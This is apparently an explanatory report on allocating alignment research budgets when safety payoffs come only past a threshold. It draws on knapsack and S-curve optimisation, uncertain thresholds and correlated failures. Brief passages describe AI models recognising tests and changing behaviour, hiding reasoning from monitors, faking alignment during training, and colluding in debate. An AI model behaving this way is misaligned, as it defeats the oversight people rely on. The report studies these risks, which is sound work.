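# Dividing alignment research effort when the payoff comes only past a threshold

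## Research that pays off only past a threshold

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue what the people who build and use them intend, and to keep doing so as the systems grow more capable. AI companies, universities, charities and governments all fund research on it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its alignment team's work on its *Alignment* page as understanding the risks of AI models and developing ways to keep future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless". Researchers follow very different agendas, which are lines of research with their own methods and their own accounts of how they would make AI safer. Three well-known agendas are interpretability (studying what happens inside a neural network), formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification) and evaluations (testing what a system can do or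 tends to do).

Money and skilled researchers are scarce, so a funder who backs one agenda usually has less for the others. Some alignment research may barely reduce risk until it is good enough, and then reduce it a great deal. The common advice on how to choose between agendas may not suit such research, because it assumes that a little more work adds a little more safety.

Suppose a funder can pay for ten units of work, where a unit is one small team for one year. Agenda A lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points per unit. Agenda B has no effect for the first nine units, then lowers the chance by 3 points when the tenth is complete. Putting all ten units into A lowers the chance by 1 point, and putting them all into B lowers it by 3. Splitting them evenly is worse than either option, lowering the chance by only half a point, because the five units in B have no effect.

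If the funder allocates one unit at a time, always where it will do the most good, the first unit goes to A, because it would add 0.1 there and nothing in B. Each later unit also does more good in A, so A gets all ten and B never starts. With a budget of only nine units, however, A really is the better choice, unless somebody else will pay for B's tenth.

The funder in the example knows three things that nobody knows about real research: how much work B needs, that B will succeed, and that an unfinished B is worth nothing. The last matters most. If each unit of work on an unfinished B lowered the risk by 0.15 points, the unit-at-a-time funder would pick B from the start and the difficulty would disappear. Much of the disagreement about alignment funding is about how much partial credit there is, meaning safety value from research that falls short of its full aim.

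### Four shapes of return

The marginal return on an agenda is the extra value produced by the next unit of money or work. Effective Altruism Concepts' reference page *thinking at the margin* distinguishes this from the average return, which is the total value divided by all the units so far. Marginal returns are below the average when they are falling and above it when they are rising. In the example, B's tenth unit has a marginal return of 3 points, while B's average return over all ten units is 0.3.

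Each shape is named for how the marginal return changes as effort accumulates. The everyday cases below, except the linear one, come from *Concave and convex altruism*, an essay on how increasing returns affect the usual rules for giving.

| Shape | What the next unit of effort buys | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The same as the last unit | Buying identical tins at a fixed price |
| Diminishing | Less than the last unit | Spending more on a restaurant meal |
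| S-shaped | More than the last unit at first, less later on | Digging down to a buried gold deposit, then emptying it |
| Step-shaped | Almost nothing, until some level where the value jumps | Winning votes for one side of a yes-or-no decision |

Let V(x) be the total reduction in risk from x units of work. For a pure step, V(x) = 0 below a threshold T and V(x) = J from T onwards, where J is the size of the jump. The marginal return is zero everywhere except at T. An S-shaped return is a smoothed version of this step, in which the slope of V rises to a maximum and then declines.

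Projects whose payoff arrives all at once at a threshold are probably rare, but many projects do yield little at the beginning. A photographer has to travel to the job and set up the lights before taking the first picture, and each further picture then takes little extra effort. Other projects are worth much less in part than whole, and *Concave and convex altruism* gives the example of a zoo that would rather have a whole lion or a whole zebra than half of each. The essay also doubts that returns ever increase without limit, so an S-shaped curve is more realistic for most things that start slowly.

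A step can also look like an S to a funder who is unsure where the threshold is. If the funder knows only that T lies between 8 and 20 units, each unit in that range raises the chance of having crossed it, so the expected value of the work rises gradually even though the actual value will arrive all at once.

### A threshold in the method and a threshold in the AI

People who complain that an alignment method "isn't useful yet" may mean either of two things, and they call for different responses.

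A method may be too weak to reduce risk much, as a lie detector that misses most lies would be. Its research threshold is the level of quality at which it begins to reduce risk substantially. More work brings the method closer to that threshold.

Or they may mean that AI systems are not yet capable enough for the method to matter. A funder of alignment research can do little to change when this capability threshold is reached, since that depends on the companies building the models. Capability thresholds can affect a method in three quite different ways.

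A capability threshold can make alignment research necessary. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He expected such systems to have so much autonomy that he considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". On this view, the ability to look inside a model is already desirable but becomes indispensable once systems are that capable.

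More capable models can also make a line of research feasible. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives the example of models that realise they are being tested and change their behaviour as a result. Researchers could not run useful experiments on this until models were good enough at recognising tests, and more funding before then would not have changed that.

Growing capability can also make a method obsolete, and the same change may make another method necessary. Researchers now catch many problems by reading what a model writes, including the reasoning it writes out before answering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a growing concern at Anthropic that this will catch fewer problems, because more capable models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Lindsey also concludes that tools for inspecting a model's internal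 activity have become more urgent.

It is easy to slide from one kind of threshold to the other. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, which sounds like a claim that interpretability must be finished in time or else count for nothing. But the same essay calls the race "not an all-or-nothing matter", on the grounds that every advance improves people's ability to diagnose what is wrong with a model. Someone can believe in a capability threshold, in other words, and still expect steady returns on the research. What the capability threshold adds is a deadline. (AI systems able to do alignment research themselves would be one more capability threshold, with consequences for when to spend.)

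### Three agendas

Interpretability starts from the fact that developers design how a neural network is trained but not what it learns. Training produces an enormous collection of numbers that nobody wrote. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches to understanding such a network. Researchers can break it into components, hypothesize what each one does, and test the hypothesis. Or they can start with a concept, such as deception, and search for components that correspond to it.

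The argument that the payoff comes in a step goes back at least to *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), in which Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah wanted to be able to make safety claims such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning normally deals in average performance, which cannot support such a claim. With a complete set of the network's features, the separate concepts it represents internally, researchers might be able to check each one and make claims about everything the model might do. If the set were incomplete, the model's lying could involve features nobody had mapped. Olah called this a "vague, highly speculative idea".

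Many other uses don't need a complete map. An alarm that catches only some dangerous behaviour is still worth having, particularly if it misses different cases from the other alarms. Interpretability researchers disagree about which kind of use to aim for. *An ambitious vision for interpretability* defends pursuing full understanding as a big bet with a big payoff. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that it had turned from complete reverse-engineering to narrower problems where it could check its solutions.

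Part of the apparent threshold may come from how progress is measured. According to *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures of understanding that researchers can devise, so the field tracks its progress with weaker ones. Years of steady improvement would still score zero on the strongest measures, but that score would not show whether the work had any value for safety.

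Formal verification comes from mathematics and software engineering. Researchers specify in a formal language what a program must do or must never do. They then write a proof that the program meets this specification, and a computer checks every step. The proof covers every situation that its assumptions allow, whereas testing can only sample the situations a program might meet. In AI, researchers might try to prove properties of a neural network itself, or of the ordinary software around it that limits what it can reach.

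It is easy to see why formal verification might pay off only past a threshold. A proof with a missing step establishes nothing, and verifying one component helps little if an unverified one can still cause harm. Yet researchers can also prove modest properties of single components, and each such proof may rule out one way for things to go wrong. Specifications are a further difficulty, because they have to be mathematical and it is far from clear how to express "does no harm" in mathematics. Even a flawless proof could leave the real risk unchanged if the specification is wrong.

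Evaluations, or evals, are tests of AI systems. Some measure capability, such as whether a model can find and exploit a security flaw. Others look for propensity, such as whether a model tends to cheat when given the chance. Most evaluators give the system tasks and record what it does, though they can also examine its internals.

It is less obvious why the value of evals should come in a step, because even a crude test will catch a crude problem. One reason is that a test reduces risk only if somebody acts on it, and a company may not delay a release over a result it considers weak. Another is that a poor test can mislead. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* describes a hypothetical lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception. If the systems that matter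 most are also the best at seeing through tests, an eval may be worth little for assessing them until it is hard to fool. There is also a threshold in model capability, since a test that works on this year's model can stop working on the next.

### What follows from the shape

Donors who want to do the most good often give to whatever has the highest marginal return, and switch when something else overtakes it. This rule works if every option has diminishing returns, because the best opportunities within each option come first and donors never have to fund a stretch of poor results to reach better ones. They end up spreading their money across several options until another dollar would do the same amount of good in each.

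The familiar preference for neglected problems rests on a similar assumption. *Concave and convex altruism* uses a simplified model in which progress grows with the logarithm of effort. The total impact of x units of work is S × T × ln(x), where S is the value of solving the whole problem and T measures how readily it yields to work. The marginal return is S × T ÷ x, so, all else equal, the next unit of work achieves twice as much on a problem that has received half as much work. The essay warns that this tidy result depends on the choice of a logarithm. If returns are step-shaped, the first unit of work in an untouched field may achieve nothing, and a problem can be too neglected to be a good place for a small donation.

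When returns increase, always taking the best next step (the marginal rule) can miss a better option that small improvements don't lead to. If two projects have identical and steadily rising returns over the whole range that a funder can afford, the funder does best to put everything into one of them. Instead of the marginal rule, the essay suggests estimating what a project would deliver in a reasonable best case, multiplying by the chance of getting there, and dividing by the full cost of a serious attempt.

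Thresholds also make disagreements about a project matter more to its funding. Under diminishing returns, a slightly lower opinion of a project leads to a slightly smaller grant. But when a project needs a large sum before it achieves anything, a borderline funder has to choose between giving that sum and giving nothing. A modest change of mind about how far off the threshold lies could therefore move an agenda's whole budget.

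A threshold can also make a gamble worth taking. Suppose the donor in the opening example has only five units and can toss a fair coin for double or nothing. Five units in A are worth half a point. The coin toss gives an even chance of ten units, enough to complete B for 3 points, so it is worth 1.5 points on average. A donor who cares only about the expected reduction in risk should take the bet. A safer option is to find a second donor with five units, but then each has to trust the other to pay. Similarly, ten donors facing ten equally promising projects would all gain from settling on the same one. Crowdfunding sites deal with the risk that others won't contribute enough by returning everyone's money if a project misses its target.

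This does not show that concentration is right for alignment. *Concave and convex altruism* lists as a misconception the idea that an option with increasing returns always beats one with diminishing returns. If partial progress on the agendas is worth a lot, the ordinary advice to spread money still applies, and a funder who stakes everything on one agenda takes a large risk for no reason.

The evidence about which case holds is indirect, because nobody can rerun the history of alignment research with the money spent differently. A funder can use allocation theory and models of when to spend to decide what to do if a threshold exists, but neither can establish that one does. Arguments about partial progress bear directly on that question, because they concern how an unfinished method would or would not prevent harm. In laboratory games, volunteers decide how much to contribute to a project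 that pays only if the group reaches a target. The results give some idea of whether separate funders could concentrate their money at all. Grant data provide evidence on whether larger and more concentrated awards produce more science.

We know how past research programmes that staked a great deal on one result turned out, but none of them was about AI. The alignment agendas' own records are more relevant. They show how interpretability tools perform in controlled tests and on deployed models, what completed proofs required and covered, and whether evaluations measured the right thing and changed anyone's decision. Funding records and expert surveys show which payoff shape people in the field seem to expect. Those people could all be wrong, and a field that funds only research with early results would have trouble finding that out.

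## Dividing a budget when the thresholds are known

Dividing the budget would be awkward even for a funder who knew exactly what each agenda would achieve with any amount of money. The reasons are easier to see without uncertainty about those results.

### Pure steps

Suppose a budget of 10 units can be divided among three agendas, each of which achieves nothing until it is fully funded. A needs 6 units and is then worth 6 (in percentage points of risk reduction, for example). B and C need 5 units each and are then worth 4 each. Suppose also, for now, that the values add up.

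An even split gives each agenda 3.33 units, which isn't enough to complete any of them. A funder who starts with the best value per unit picks A, which returns 1 per unit while B and C return 0.8. Completing A is worth 6, but the remaining 4 units can't complete B or C. The best plan is to fund B and C instead, which uses the whole budget and is worth 8.

Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, after a hiker deciding what to pack under a weight limit. The answer can flip as the budget grows:

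| Budget in units | Best selection | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | B or C | 4 |
| 6 to 9 | A | 6 |
| 10 | B and C | 8 |
| 11 to 15 | A, with either B or C | 10 |
| 16 | All three | 14 |

A funder whose budget rises from 9 to 10 should drop A. At 11, the funder should support A again and drop B or C. Research teams could not plan around such changes, so a funder who expected to have 11 units next year would probably keep supporting A in the meantime.

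Similar reversals occur in less artificial settings. Joshi, Rumpler and colleagues (2023) simulated dividing a limited stock of vaccine between two populations, one twice the size of the other, in *Comparative performance of between-population vaccine allocation strategies with applications for emerging pandemics*. The threshold is herd immunity, the level of immunity at which an epidemic can no longer grow. When doses were very scarce, the best plan gave them all to the smaller population. With a somewhat larger stock, the best plan switched abruptly to giving every dose to the larger population. Once there were enough doses for both populations to reach their thresholds, it was best to divide them in proportion to population.

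In the same simulations, the best plan often prevented only slightly more infections than proportional shares did, which is a reason not to make too much of this result. The difference was probably small because a vaccine protects the person who receives it even if the population never reaches herd immunity. A pure step payoff gives no such partial benefit below the threshold.

An even split can do much worse than concentrating where partial effort really is worthless. Wu (2004), in *Using Sciences to Improve the Economic Efficiency of Conservation Policies*, cites estimates that the northern spotted owl's chance of survival is zero when suitable habitat covers less than 10% of the landscape, 80% at 15%, and 95% at 20%. If the budget can restore only 10% of the land in each of two watersheds, Wu counts the benefit as zero, whereas restoring 20% of one gives the owls there a 95% chance. Wu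 advises getting one area past its threshold before starting on another. But with 50% more money, the funder could restore 15% in both places, and two populations with an 80% chance each are better than one with 95%. Concentrating is better only while the budget is too small to take both areas past the threshold.

*Hybrid Combinatorial Optimization* (Srivastava and Bullo, 2011) sets out a standard shortcut for a funder with a long list of step-shaped projects. The funder ranks the projects by value per unit of budget and selects them in order until the next one doesn't fit. The funder then compares the total value of the selected projects with the value of that next project alone, and funds whichever is worth more. If each project would fit in the budget by itself, the result is worth at least half as much as the best possible plan. The selected projects and the one that didn't fit have the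 highest value per unit and together need more than the whole budget, so their combined value is at least that of the best plan, and the more valuable of the two options is worth at least half of it.

In the example, the shortcut leads to funding A, which yields 6 out of a possible 8. Skipping the final comparison can lose most of the available value, because a funder might spend 1 unit on a small bargain and then be unable to fund a far more valuable project that needs all 10.

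All this assumes the costs are known. If they are random, a funder also has to consider whether they tend to overrun together. *Mixed-Integer Linear Programming Approximations for the Stochastic Knapsack* (2025) estimates that ignoring such correlations causes a non-negligible loss.

### Agendas with S-shaped returns

Most research presumably has some value before it is complete. Consider an agenda whose value is f(x) = x² ÷ (x² + 16), where x is the number of units it receives. One unit gives a value of 0.06, four units give 0.5 and eight give 0.8, and the value never reaches 1. The curve steepens up to about 2.3 units and then flattens.

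Suppose two such agendas have 2 units each, so that both are still on the accelerating part of the curve. Their combined value is 0.40. Moving one unit from one agenda to the other raises this to 0.42, and moving the second unit raises it to 0.50. Each transfer adds more value than the last because the agenda that gains money moves to a steeper part of its curve, while the one that loses money moves to a flatter part. The same argument works for agendas with different curves, provided the money moves to the one with the steeper curve. The best plan therefore never leaves two agendas on the accelerating part.

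The best division can leave one agenda short of its threshold, though. Suppose that each of two agendas is worth (x ÷ 10)² up to 10 units and gains nothing beyond that, and the budget is 15. Giving 10 to one and 5 to the other is worth 1.25, while giving 7.5 to each is worth about 1.13. Srivastava and Bullo, who studied how a security guard should divide time between camera feeds, miss this case. They concluded that if the curves are identical, everything that gets any time should get the same amount. Their proof assumes that every funded item is past its steepest point, which is often but not always true.

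Equal grants are best for f(x) = x² ÷ (x² + 16), so with identical agendas the funder only has to decide how many to support. With three available and a budget of 8, funding one is worth 0.80, funding two is worth 1.00 and funding all three is worth 0.92. Two is best because the first four units in an agenda add 0.5 and the next four add only 0.3. Funding a third agenda would reduce each grant to 2.67 units, just past the point where f is steepest.

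The best number of agendas to fund rises from one to two when the budget passes about 5.7 units, and from two to three at about 9.8. At that second point, the third agenda's funding jumps from zero to 3.3 units, and the other two each lose a third of theirs. These results assume that the agendas' values add up, so a second useful agenda is worth as much as the first.

Grants may also have an upper limit, perhaps because there are only so many qualified researchers for an agenda to hire. Fravel, Hildebrand and Travis (2022), in *Continuous Equality Knapsack with Probit-Style Objectives*, studied identical curves with such a limit, assuming that each curve flattens in a mirror image of the way it steepens. They proved that there is always an optimal plan that gives each recipient nothing, the maximum, or an intermediate amount that is the same for everyone who gets one. The problem came from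 drawing electoral districts, where the chance that a district elects a Black representative is an S-shaped function of the share of its voters who are Black.

### The smallest grant worth making

A minimum grant can be read off an S-curve by drawing a steep line from the origin and pivoting it down until it just touches the curve. The average return per unit is highest at the point of contact. For f, this point is at 4 units, where the average return is 0.125 per unit.

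A grant of 4 units is the smallest sensible one if the funder has another use for the money with a steady return per unit. A grant of 2 units returns 0.10 per unit, which beats an alternative that returns 0.08, but a grant of 4 is better still because it returns more per unit on twice as many units. If the alternative returns 0.10 per unit, the best grant is about 4.8 units. The best grant shrinks to 4 as the alternative's return rises to 0.125, then drops straight to zero if the return rises further. Srivastava and Bullo describe this jump as the source of the knapsack-like behaviour of S-curves.

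The minimum is less strict when the money has no other use. A funder who must spend exactly 6 units on these agendas does better with two grants of 3, together worth 0.72, than with one grant of 6, worth 0.69. So a funder with a fixed alignment budget should use the tangent point as a guide to when grants are getting too small, and should make a grant below the steepest point only with leftover money.

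### How hard the calculation is

With S-curves, the marginal rule can leave a funder stuck at a plan that only a large change would improve, so finding the best plan requires another method. Agrali and Geunes (2009), in *Solving knapsack problems with S-curve return functions*, showed that dividing a budget between S-curves is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case without its running time growing extremely fast as options are added.

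*Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* (Udell and Boyd, 2014) gives a short proof that a broader version of the problem, which allows many constraints besides the budget, is hard. The proof uses a score that penalises any value strictly between 0 and 1, so the best possible score requires every variable to be exactly 0 or 1. Solving this version would therefore also solve a notoriously hard problem about yes-or-no choices. The talk slides *Sigmoidal Programming* (Udell and Boyd, 2013) add that this version is hard even to approximate.

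A funder choosing between three agendas can compare all eight possible sets. Longer lists are usually manageable too. If money comes in whole units, a computer can add one option at a time, working out the best plan for every budget up to the full amount. With 20 options and 100 units, that takes about 100,000 comparisons. Agrali and Geunes also discuss an efficient approximation for the whole-unit problem.

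Udell and Boyd's method replaces the early part of each S-curve with the straight line up to the tangent point. This makes the problem easy to solve, and the method then corrects the answer step by step. In a test with 36 simulated auctions, it got within 0.01 of the best result after solving 17 of these easy problems. Nearly every auction in the solution got either no money or enough to reach the flattening part of its curve.

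They also show that when a single budget is the only constraint, the first uncorrected answer falls short by at most the largest gap between any one curve and its straight line. For f this gap is about 0.07, however many agendas there are. But with steps, the gap can be almost the whole value of an agenda. In the example that opened the report, B needed ten units, and the straight line values B at 0.3 points per unit. A funder with nine units who relied on that line would put them all into B and achieve nothing, when A would have delivered 0.9. Fravel and colleagues warn that this approximation can be arbitrarily bad. The obvious precaution is to exclude any agenda that the budget can't complete.

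### When one success is enough, or every agenda must succeed

Adding up the values makes sense if each agenda deals with a different part of the risk. But interpretability and evals might both be ways of finding out whether a model is deceptive. If either one would be enough to find out, a second success adds little, and the agendas are substitutes. If preventing a catastrophe required both a reliable test and a proven way to contain a model that fails it, the agendas that develop them would be complements.

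Let f now be the chance that an agenda succeeds, and assume that successes are independent. If one success is enough, the chance of at least one is 1 minus the chance that every funded agenda fails. If all three agendas must succeed, the chance that they do is the product of their individual chances.

| Budget | Agendas funded equally | Total if values add | Chance if one success is enough | Chance if all three must succeed |
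|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | One | 0.80 | 80% | 0% |
| 8 | Two | 1.00 | 75% | 0% |
| 8 | Three | 0.92 | 67% | 3% |
| 16 | One | 0.94 | 94% | 0% |
| 16 | Two | 1.60 | 96% | 0% |
| 16 | Three | 1.92 | 95% | 26% |

With substitutes and a budget of 8 units, the funder should put everything into one agenda, which gives an 80% chance of success. Splitting the budget equally between two agendas gives a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. The split produces more successes on average (1 rather than 0.8), but a quarter of the time both agendas succeed and the second success is wasted. With 16 units, the funder should split the budget equally between two agendas, because this gives a 96% chance of at least one success, compared with 94% if all 16 units go to one.

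People often assume that substitutes call for more variety, as a hedge against failure. Here they raise the smallest sensible grant from 4 units to about 7.9, and a second agenda becomes worthwhile only when the budget passes 11.3 units, up from 5.7. The hedge is real, but a funder has to be able to afford two agendas that each have a decent chance. (If they are likely to fail together, a second one is worth even less.)

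The economics of research is more favourable to variety. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, argue that society should generally back several projects on any problem worth pursuing, even though only the best result counts. They allow an exception where increasing returns outweigh the benefits of diversification, but most of their analysis uses cost curves chosen to exclude that complication. A funder therefore can't use the analysis to determine whether the exception applies to alignment.

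*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) finds that a funder should support more approaches when success is worth more and when each approach is less likely to work. Suppose each approach costs 1 unit and has a 20% chance of success, and the first success is worth 10. The first approach adds 2 in expected value, the fourth adds 1.02 and the fifth 0.82, so the funder should stop at four. If success were worth 20, the funder should support seven. But each approach here has a fixed price and fixed odds, so adding one takes no money from the others. The funder in the table has to split a fixed budget, so every extra agenda makes the others less likely to succeed.

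Parallel work looks best when a cheap first stage reveals which approach to continue. Scherer describes an example by the economist Richard Nelson in which the US Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million. Each design has a 40% chance of being good and needing another $50 million to finish, and a 60% chance of being poor and needing another $100 million. The expected total cost is $90 million with one prototype. Building two lowers it to $88 million, because at least one will usually be good. Testing up to three designs one after another lowers it to about $80 million, but takes longer. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, thought the case for parallel work was clearest when the technical advance sought is large, the best approach is very uncertain and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. An alignment agenda doesn't meet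 the condition about prototype cost if it has to be nearly finished before anyone can tell whether it works.

If the agendas are complements, so that all three must succeed, an even split is better than concentrating the budget, even when each share is small, because leaving one agenda out makes the whole effort worthless. An even split of 8 units gives a 3% chance that all three succeed, and an even split of 24 gives 51%. Udell and Boyd describe a factory whose output depends on its scarcest input, so more of any other input adds nothing. If the agendas are also pure steps, their thresholds combine into one large threshold. A, B and C from the first example would need 16 units in total, so a funder with 10 should either find partners or spend the money elsewhere.

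### A small donor

Most donors can't fund an agenda by themselves, so what they achieve depends on what others have already given. With a pure step, a small grant matters only if it brings the total up to the threshold. If A needs 6 units and has 5.5, a donor with half a unit can add 6 points of value by giving it to A.

On an S-curve, a small donor should give where the slope is steepest, which is the usual marginal rule. Suppose values add and three agendas with the curve f have received 0, 2.3 and 8 units. A further 0.1 units would add 0.0006 to the first, 0.016 to the second and 0.004 to the third, so the most neglected agenda is the worst choice. Joshi and colleagues found something similar when one of their two populations already had some immunity. The best plan favoured the population closer to its threshold, but doses beyond the threshold did little good, so the plan was risky if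 existing immunity had been misjudged.

A small donor's choice of agenda matters much less if a large funder has already divided the money well. The payoff curves of the partly funded agendas then have equal slopes, as Fravel and colleagues prove for identical curves, so a little extra money does about as much good in any of them. Small donors have the most to gain from choosing carefully when others have divided their money badly.

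Whether the agendas are substitutes matters here too. Suppose one agenda has 8 units, another has none, and one success is enough. A donor with fewer than 4 units should add to the first agenda, and a donor with more than 4 should start the second. With exactly 4, either choice raises the chance of success from 80% to 90%. If three agendas have 8, 8 and 2 units and all must succeed, the money should go to the one with 2 units. One more unit for that agenda raises the overall chance from 13% to 23%, while one more for either of the others adds about half a percentage point.

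All of these figures depend on the assumption that other people's grants are fixed. If a larger funder would have closed the gap anyway, the small donor has saved that funder some money, and the donation is worth as much as whatever the funder does with the savings.

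## Dividing a budget when the thresholds are unknown

Real funders don't know how much work an alignment agenda needs, perhaps not even to the nearest factor of ten. This makes their problem easier in one respect, because they have to act on expected value, and when the threshold is unknown, expected value rises gradually with the amount of work funded instead of jumping at a single point.

Suppose research yields a value J once effort reaches a threshold T, and nothing before that. The expected value of x units of effort is then J × P(T ≤ x). One more unit adds J times the chance that the threshold lies within that unit, so expected value rises fastest where the funder thinks the threshold is most likely to be. It jumps from zero to J at T if the funder is sure of T, but rises gradually if the funder has no idea where T lies.

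### One problem of unknown difficulty

Suppose the threshold could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 billion. We can model this uncertainty with a log-uniform distribution, which gives every doubling within the range the same chance of containing the threshold. The chance of success after spending x is then ln(x ÷ $10 million) ÷ ln(1000), so each doubling adds ln 2 ÷ ln 1000, or about 10 percentage points. Going from $5 billion to $10 billion adds the same 10 points as going from $10 million to $20 million, but costs 500 times as much.

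Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Prioritising under uncertainty*, an Oxford lecture, proposed models like this for problems of unknown difficulty. In an essay on the same subject, Cotton-Barratt assumes that a problem is completely solved at some level of resources and not at all below it. Proving a famous conjecture is an example, since nobody knows in advance how hard it will be and one proof is enough. The argument for logarithmic returns is that somebody this ignorant should have beliefs about the resources needed that form a broad, smooth hump on a logarithmic scale. Any short stretch of the hump is nearly flat, so each doubling of resources within it is about equally valuable.

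The essay also gives a rough test for whether someone is ignorant enough, which is that they should put no more than a 30% chance on the threshold lying between X and 10X, whatever X is. The example above narrowly fails because each factor of ten has a one-in-three chance, but Cotton-Barratt allows for a stricter or looser figure.

This gives a reason for the logarithm in the formula S × T × ln(x), which the first section used to explain why people favour neglected problems. It also suggests that a bad guess about difficulty may not matter much. In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt estimates the value of an extra dollar as p × B ÷ (R × ln(y/z)), where B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is current yearly spending, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending grows from z to y. For nuclear fusion, he assumes a yearly benefit of $1,000 billion, yearly spending of $5 billion and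 a 50% chance of success by the time resources have grown a hundredfold, which gives $22 of benefit per dollar. If resources had to grow ten-thousandfold for the same chance, the estimate would fall only to $11.

Most of that value comes from getting the solution sooner, assuming other funders would have reached it eventually. A method for controlling a dangerous AI system may be worth little if it arrives after the system does, so for alignment the chance of finishing in time may matter more than the average time saved.

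### Where the logarithm fails

When a funder believes the threshold lies within a narrow range, the chance of success is almost a step function of spending. If that range is $80 million to $120 million, spending the first $80 million gives no chance of success, and spending another $20 million raises the chance to 55%. The advice for known thresholds then applies with little change.

The logarithm also fails below the lowest plausible threshold. Cotton-Barratt's example is a task that combines a puzzle of unknown difficulty with 1,000 units of predictable, repetitive work. Even if the puzzle turns out to be easy, the researchers can't finish with less than 1,000 units of work. An alignment method might be like this if it had to be run on a full-sized model before anyone could rely on it, because somebody would have to pay for that computing whatever the method turned out to be. The funder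 therefore needs to add a factor to the fusion formula for whether success is plausible yet, and that factor can be close to zero.

In the $10 million to $10 billion example, this floor creates a minimum sensible grant. The first $10 million achieves nothing, and the average return per dollar is highest at about $27 million, where the chance of success is 14%. Suppose several untouched agendas all have this range and their values add. A funder with $30 million should give it all to one agenda, for a 16% chance of success, because splitting it equally between two gives each only a 6% chance. Funding two agendas becomes better than funding one when the budget passes $40 million, and funding three becomes better than funding two when it passes $67.5 million.

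Above that level, a funder who doesn't know the thresholds does better by spreading the budget. With $300 million, three grants of $100 million produce one success on average, while a single $300 million grant has a 49% chance of producing one. If the funder knew that every threshold was $316 million, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, $300 million would achieve nothing however the funder divided it.

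The smooth curve shows only the funder's expected payoff. Each $100 million grant still has a two-in-three chance of failing completely, so an agenda's backers could be right about the odds and get nothing for the money.

The results themselves may grow smoothly with effort if an agenda consists of many separate problems. Cotton-Barratt considers a field whose problems range widely in difficulty, with benefits unrelated to how hard they are. Solving the easiest problems first gives roughly logarithmic returns, because there are about the same number of problems at each level of difficulty and each level takes several times more work than the one below. Returns diminish even if researchers can't tell which problems are easy. In one example, 100 equally valuable problems each take 5% more work than the last, and researchers divide their effort equally among the unsolved ones. They solve 16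 problems with 200 units of work, 58 with 1,000 and 81 with 2,000.

This doesn't work if one discovery is worth far more than the rest. Interpretability might have hundreds of solvable problems, with most of its safety value depending on just one, such as reliably detecting deception. The funder would then again face a single problem of unknown difficulty.

### Running approaches in parallel

All this assumes that a second success is worth as much as the first. If one success is enough, spreading the budget can still be better. With $300 million and three agendas of the kind just described, funding all three equally gives a 70% chance of at least one success, compared with 49% for funding only one. The S-curves of the previous section favoured one agenda at a small budget because their returns accelerated for a while, whereas here returns diminish as soon as spending passes the floor.

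The usual argument for parallel research is simpler. If four independent approaches each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

Parallel work also saves time. Scherer gives the schedule for the fighter aircraft example in Richard Nelson's 1961 paper on the subject. With one prototype the aircraft takes 58 months on average, and with two built side by side it takes 51. Testing up to three designs in turn takes about 15 months longer than building two at once but saves nearly $8 million, so it is the better choice only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

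A mixture of the two can be better than either. Scherer calculated the most profitable plans for a project in which each experiment costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year. If all the experiments have to run in one year, the best plan has 108 experiments and a 66% chance of success. If they can run over two years, the best plan has 174 experiments and an 83% chance. The funder can plan more experiments over two years because a success in the first year makes the second year's experiments unnecessary. Adding a third or fourth year raises profits only slightly.

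### When the approaches fail together

The 76% figure depends heavily on the four approaches being independent. Suppose they all rely on an assumption that has a 50% chance of being false, and all fail if it is. To keep each approach's overall chance of success at 30%, give each an independent 60% chance if the assumption is true. The chance of at least one success is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴), or 49%. Adding more approaches that rely on the same assumption can never raise it above 50%.

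| Number of approaches | Chance of a success if independent | Chance with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |

A fifth approach that shares the assumption adds less than 1 percentage point to the overall chance of success, while one that doesn't rely on it would add 5 points even if its own chance were only 10%. A funder who ranked proposals by their individual chances would therefore choose the wrong one. It might be better still to spend the next grant on finding out whether the assumption is true, since there is a 50% chance that it's false and all the money going into the four approaches is wasted.

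Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether alignment methods share assumptions like this by judging seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. They were concerned with layers of protection used at the same time, but the arithmetic is similar. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion when their failures are independent, but 10% when they always fail together.

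Dung and Mai found that the three techniques that are easiest to adopt could fail for many of the same reasons. These are training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three could fail if a model learned early on to fake good behaviour, or if checking a task were about as hard as doing it. Training on human ratings could also fail once models were too capable for people to judge their work, and the other two could fail if capabilities jumped suddenly. Six of the seven techniques could fail if models generalised from their alignment training in dangerous ways. The exception was Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. They expect it to perform worse than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would give companies a strong reason not to use it.

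Dung and Mai's example of interpretability is representation engineering, in which researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty and then alter it. They consider it vulnerable to early deception but not to most of the other conditions. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, has nearly the opposite weaknesses. It might expose deception, but the two systems could collude. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining the two techniques. They also argue that a funder should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances as other techniques.

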